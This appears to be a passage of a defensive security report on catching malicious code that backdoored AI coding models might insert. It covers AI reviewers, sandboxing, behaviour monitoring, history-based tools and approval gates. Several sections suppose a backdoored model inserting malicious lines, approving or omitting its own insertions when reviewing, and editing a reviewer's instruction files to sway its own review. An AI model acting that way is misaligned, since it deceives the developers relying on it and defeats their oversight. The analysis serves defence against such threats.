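A reviewer that is good at finding vulnerabilities may still miss a malicious insertion. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool that concentrates on serious weaknesses such as memory errors, injection flaws and login bypasses. A script tag that correctly loads a program from an attacker's server is none of these. Pellew and Raza's test left out supply-chain attacks, and Chen and colleagues made their "malicious" changes mostly from vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced by accident. Wang and colleagues' attacks were deliberate, but a tool could still detect them by finding the weakness they created, without judging intent.

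The software company Datadog built an AI reviewer, BewAIre, that looks specifically for malicious code. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe it in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. BewAIre considers each code change along with facts about its author and project, then labels the change malicious or benign. An early version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. After six months of improving the system's instructions and examples, the company reported a rate of 0.03%. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so that improvement would cut false alarms from roughly 1,000 a week to about three.

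Some of the improvement came from telling the model to ignore patterns that had caused false alarms, including certain tests of encrypted connections. This saves work, but the model might miss a weakened identity check that resembles one of the ignored patterns.

*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes the 2026 version, which works in two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates those that look suspicious. The stronger model can look up the author's history, read other files and check whether a package name imitates a better-known one. On 690 test changes, the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to zero. The reported accuracy of 99.86% implies one error, which must have been a missed malicious change because there were no false alarms.

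The second model examines a change only if the first flags it, and the first model failed to flag web addresses that imitated Datadog's own. Doutre and colleagues fixed this with an ordinary program that compares every address with a list of likely imitations. The shop could do the same with the names of its payment and statistics providers. But an attacker could use an address that imitates no provider, such as `cdn.shop-stats.example`, so the list of approved addresses would still be the stronger check.

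BewAIre has also caught real attacks. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe malicious contributions to Datadog's open-source projects. The attacks Datadog presents in detail had warning signs such as concealed commands, misleading descriptions and unfamiliar or week-old accounts. A backdoored model's insertion would arrive under a trusted colleague's name, and a change that only weakens a setting needs no concealed commands. Datadog's rates may therefore be too optimistic for this threat. They are also the company's own figures for a system it offers to customers.

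Looking up the substituted dependency would probably help an AI reviewer more than reading the code better. The name `example-cardchek` alone is little evidence of an attack, but a model that can check the registry might find the correctly spelled package and could also inspect the contents of the misspelled one. BewAIre detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection, although a new attack could be harder to recognize than known ones.

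### When the reviewer shares the backdoor

All these results assume the reviewing model is honest. Suppose a software team uses the same backdoored open-weight model to write and review code. If the trigger is a feature of the project, as with Mada's models and the Linux kernel, it will probably be present during the review too. The model could then approve the malicious code or leave it out of its comments.

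This is an inference, since none of the studies described here asked a backdoored model to review its own insertions. The model might report them, because an attacker who trained it only to add a line while repairing code may not have changed how it reviews code. But a team can't know what the attacker trained the model to do, so it shouldn't rely on the model's review of its own code.

There is better evidence that a backdoor can pass from one model to another made from it. In research that NIST cites, backdoors survived later adjustment of the model. Two models with different names may share a backdoor if one was made from the other or both were made from the same altered model. A team should ask which original model each tool uses, though it won't always get an answer. Chen and colleagues note that CodeRabbit, for example, does not disclose its model.

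Using the same model to write and review code seems less harmful when that model has no backdoor. Wang and colleagues used Claude Code to write their attacks, and reviewers running on Claude models still caught 56% to 79% of them when each attack was in a single pull request. The two reviewers running on other companies' models caught 42% and 64%. This is weak evidence because the review tools also differed and no other model wrote attacks. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models could also usually find the bugs in their own work. The main reason to choose a reviewer whose model has a separate origin is therefore the possibility of a shared backdoor. The choice costs little, and it means that an attacker who has altered only the coding model doesn't also control the review.

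The reviewer's instructions need the same separation. GitHub says Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A backdoored agent that can edit those files could change how Copilot reviews the agent's own pull request. The shop should keep the coding agent from editing them, or require a person to approve any change to them before the AI review counts.

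## How much do several checks catch together, and at what cost in false alarms?

Reviewers and scanners usually see a change after the coding agent has run it. For example, an agent building a checkout page installs packages and runs tests on the developer's machine. If one of those packages is malicious, it can do harm before a reviewer rejects the pull request.

### Code that runs before anyone reviews it

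In July 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the npm package jscrambler. Installing it started a hidden program that collected cloud credentials, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). Two months earlier, attackers had published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, writes that this malware stole credentials even when someone cancelled the installation after its script had started. Trent advises teams to treat the affected machine as breached, because deleting the package doesn't undo the theft.

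Now that npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, attackers have begun shifting to code that runs when a program uses the package, according to *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines* (Rojas, 2026). An agent often tests a page right after writing it, so the code in `example-cardchek` could run within minutes of the agent choosing the package.

The other two changes to the checkout page are less dangerous at this stage. A developer who opens the test page will run the added script, but will probably enter a fake card number. The weakened setting does no harm until somebody exploits it.

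### Isolated environments and limits on outgoing connections

A team can reduce this early danger by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can use and which addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why both restrictions are necessary. A malicious program could send private keys to an attacker if its connections weren't limited, or alter the system to regain network access if its file access weren't. By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets commands change files only in the project's folder but read most files on the computer, so the limits on connections are especially important.

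These limits wouldn't normally stop the shop's agent from installing the wrong package. Copilot's default list of permitted addresses includes the main package registries, and so does the list of common dependencies that teams can choose for Codex, described in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. But the limits would make it harder for the package to send stolen data to its author. When Copilot's firewall blocks a connection, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command responsible. A reviewer who would have overlooked the missing letter in the package's name might well ask why a package for checking card numbers was contacting an unknown server.

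This protection has gaps. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover the steps that set up the agent's environment. Codex turns off the agent's internet access by default, but its setup scripts run first, with full access. If an earlier change has already added `example-cardchek` to the project's dependency list, the setup may install and run it outside these limits. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let stolen data out.

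A team can download all the dependencies first and then cut off the build system's network access. Practitioners at an industry meeting considered this more reliable than using only packages' reputation scores (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026, *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*).

A sandbox can add very little computing overhead, but setting one up takes more effort. Wang and Zheng (2026) report in *Sandlock* that their lightweight sandbox added about five milliseconds to a program's startup. In an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), only 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, and 35 (51%) never had. Of the 33 who had ever used one, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with recreating their usual setup and seven with sharing files. Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts and courses, and a third of them worked in security, so use may be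 lower among ordinary developers. Most of those who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it, so inconvenience is only part of the reason people don't use one.

A sandbox also protects the developer's machine much better than it protects the shop's customers. The agent needs write access to the project, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with this access can still modify the code. Any malicious code it inserts leaves the sandbox in the pull request, along with the work the developer asked for.

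### Watching what a changed program does

Isolation makes it safer to run a change and observe it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors this way. A backdoor here is a hidden function in ordinary software, such as a secret username that gives an attacker control. Lily monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

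Lily compares the old and new versions of a program in four steps:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from tests of earlier versions. For each input, it records which types of system call the program makes. These combinations count as normal.
2. It generates new inputs for ten minutes by altering existing ones, and keeps those that reach parts of the code the earlier inputs didn't. This technique is called fuzzing.
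3. If a new input produces a combination that isn't on the normal list, Lily runs the old version on the same input. It raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that combination too.
4. It then shows the reviewer which changed lines led to the suspicious calls.

The behavior therefore has to be both new and unusual. Suppose an update makes a program write to a log every time it starts. This behavior is new, but it also appears with the saved inputs, so Lily treats it as normal.

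One of the test cases was a real attack on vsFTPd, a file server, in which any username containing a smiley face opened a remote command line. The attackers' version differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report narrowed these down to seven.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source projects. They used 432 harmless commits (recorded changes), 13 commits with a backdoor, and 50 releases, each in a harmless and a backdoored version. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, and the researchers had made the other ten for an earlier study. Because fuzzing is partly random, they ran every test 20 times.

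| What Lily checked | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, so running it more than once would help. The false alarms were less random. Two releases of one sound library set off an alarm in every run and accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Most of the false alarms on commits came from very large merges in the PHP project.

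Lily raised far fewer false alarms because it flagged only what was both unusual and new. It would have raised false alarms on 14% of the commit runs if it had flagged everything unusual, and on 10% if it had flagged everything new. This comparison covered only harmless changes, so it doesn't show how many backdoors the stricter rule misses.

An attacker who knows about Lily could also try to corrupt its saved inputs. In a simulation of this attack, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

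### What Lily can't see

Lily needs a harness, a small test program that someone has to write to feed the generated inputs to the right part of the software. Lily can't check code that the harness never reaches. Across 337 commits that changed code, the tests reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because older harnesses were limited. Three projects with early harnesses had release detection rates of about 40%.

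Even with a good harness, Lily would miss the added script source. The shop's server would make the same kinds of system call with or without the extra line, and the script would run in the customer's browser, which Lily doesn't monitor. Lily would probably also miss a change that switched off the check of a payment server's identity, since the program would still open a connection and send data. It might detect `example-cardchek` if the package did something unusual on the server during the test. But most of the backdoors in the study let an attacker run commands, which is easier to detect from system calls than copying a card number.

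### Using the history of a project

Other tools look at a project's history instead of the code's behavior. Anomalicious, which can flag unusual dependency changes, found 8 of 15 malicious commits. Gonzalez and colleagues call this result preliminary. Thirteen of the 15 commits contained the same malware, and 12 of those were in projects with fewer than 100 commits.

One of the eight was the event-stream commit that added flatmap-stream. Anomalicious rated the commit's author as trusted, but flagged the commit because it changed the dependency files and touched four files, when the author's average was 1.7. The commit broke a third of the tool's rules, just enough to trigger an alarm at the setting used in this test.

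Anomalicious's low alarm rate comes from a separate test on 100 npm projects, where a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged. At that threshold, the tool would have missed the event-stream attack. At the looser threshold, it flagged 11 of event-stream's 291 commits, or 3.8%. A team therefore shouldn't expect both the published detection rate and the very low alarm rate.

Anomalicious missed seven malicious commits, all from contributors who counted as trusted, as a developer using a backdoored model normally would. Another history-based tool, by Ganz and colleagues, caught 15 of 19 attacks but raised false alarms on almost 11% of harmless changes, according to Kokkonis and colleagues.

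### When nearly every change is harmless

As with package scanners, even a tool with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one change in 10,000 is malicious and a tool has Lily's rates for single commits, catching 90% of malicious changes and flagging 0.2% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 changes, it would catch an average of 0.9 malicious ones and flag about 20 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

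That could still be a good tool. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it would get about 14 false alarms a month. Each might be quick to read, since Lily's reports on releases averaged no more than a dozen lines. At the rates of Ganz and colleagues' tool, the company would get about 750 false alarms a month, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be right. People who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms are unlikely to examine the next one carefully.

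The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how common malicious changes are. If one change in 1,000 were malicious, about 31% of the alarms from a tool with Lily's rates would be right. Malicious changes could be far more common for a team whose project triggers the backdoor, since Mada's models added their extra line to every kernel fix. If a backdoored model tampered with one change in ten, about 98% of the alarms would be right. Several unrelated alarms about the same model's work should therefore worry a team much more than a single one, even if each looks minor.

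### Adding a scanner to a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 68% of changes, as at He and colleagues' company, and finds 45% of the flaws in them, as in the 2021 review experiment. The reviewer then catches about 31% of all flaws (0.68 × 0.45). Suppose a scanner also checks every change and flags 46.5% of the flawed ones, which was Semgrep's rate on old C and C++ projects. The reviewer misses 69.4% of flaws and the scanner misses 53.5%. If their misses are independent, both miss about 37% (0.694 × 0.535), so together they catch about 63%.

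This figure is only an illustration, because the three rates come from different programming languages and settings, and nearly all the flaws were accidental or imitated accidental ones. The scanner's rate is especially doubtful. Many of Semgrep's warnings on vulnerable code were probably coincidental, and would help only if someone investigating them happened to find the real flaw. If the scanner's rate is instead the 17.5% that Semgrep found in Python web applications, the total falls to about 43%.

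Semgrep would also raise about 4,800 false alarms for every 10,000 changes if it flagged harmless changes as often as it flagged the repaired code. Counting an alarm from either check raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, while requiring two signals to agree, as Lily does, lowers both.

Assuming independence probably also overstates how much the checks catch together, because different checks tend to miss the same things. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, CodeQL and Semgrep together found 58% of the vulnerable samples, while independent scanners with the same detection rates would have found 70%.

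As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all flaws are familiar and half are obscure. The reviewer finds 65% of the familiar flaws and 25% of the obscure ones in the changes they read, an average of 45%. The scanner finds 83% of the familiar flaws and 10% of the obscure ones, an average of 46.5%.

| Type of flaw | Caught by the reviewer, who reads 68% of changes | Caught by the scanner | Caught by at least one |
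|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 83% | 91% |
| Obscure | 17% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 31% | 46.5% | 58% |

The average rates are the same as before, but the share of flaws the two checks catch together drops from 63% to 58%. An attacker can also choose the type of flaw. If every planted flaw is obscure, together they catch only a quarter of them.

Adding a third check can make the combined detection rate look much better than it is. An independent tool with Lily's 90% detection rate would raise the original 63% to 96%. But if the malicious change is a script that runs only in customers' browsers, Lily's detection rate is effectively zero and the combined rate stays at 63%. A team has to ask whether each check can detect the particular change at all before combining the rates.

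### Requiring sign-off on particular changes

Telling reviewers to look for security problems could improve these figures. It helped in the 2022 review experiment, but many reviewers still missed the flaws, and it makes no difference for changes that nobody reads.

The alternative is to have a program look for a few specific kinds of change and block the merge until a named person approves them. For the shop, these would be new outside addresses, new packages and changed security settings. The approver then answers a narrow question, such as who controls a new address or why the shop needs a weaker setting.

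This avoids some of the difficulty of judging intent, which participants at the industry meeting also described. One suggestion was to check what a new version of a package lets the software do, such as contact the network or start other programs. A new network connection is worth questioning regardless of whether a careless developer or a backdoored model added it.

Some teams already do this for parts of their build systems. Participants described requiring approval for outside GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for automated builds) and pinning each one to a specific version. npm 12 handles install scripts similarly. According to npm, it lists the packages whose scripts it skipped and records any approvals in the project's `package.json` file. A reviewer can then see an approval in the pull request and question it. But the approval command can also approve every package at once. The coding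 agent shouldn't be able to give the approval, edit the list of approved items or change the program that enforces it.

Suppose 3% of changes add an address or a package or alter a security setting. The approver would get 300 questions for every 10,000 changes, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If one of those 300 changes were malicious, only about 0.3% of the questions would concern a real attack, a lower share than for Lily's alarms. But the approver can often answer by looking something up rather than finding a hidden flaw. If the approver answered correctly 80% of the time, the shop would catch 80% of malicious changes of these kinds, compared with 31% for the reviewer in the earlier calculation. The 3%, the five minutes and the 80% are assumptions, because none of the studies described here measured how well such a rule works.

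Too many questions would defeat the purpose. Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. A team that relies heavily on coding agents could easily exceed 3% because the agents add extra packages. It could keep the number down by telling agents to use existing packages where possible and by rejecting unnecessary new ones without investigating them.

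Security settings are also harder to monitor than addresses or packages. Some are in configuration files, where any change can trigger a question. Others are single instructions in ordinary code, such as the one that turns off an identity check, and detecting them requires a scanner rule for each known form. The SQL injection and the missing permission check on the order page would not trigger a question, because they involve no new address, package or setting. The shop still needs people and scanners to examine the rest of the code to catch those.
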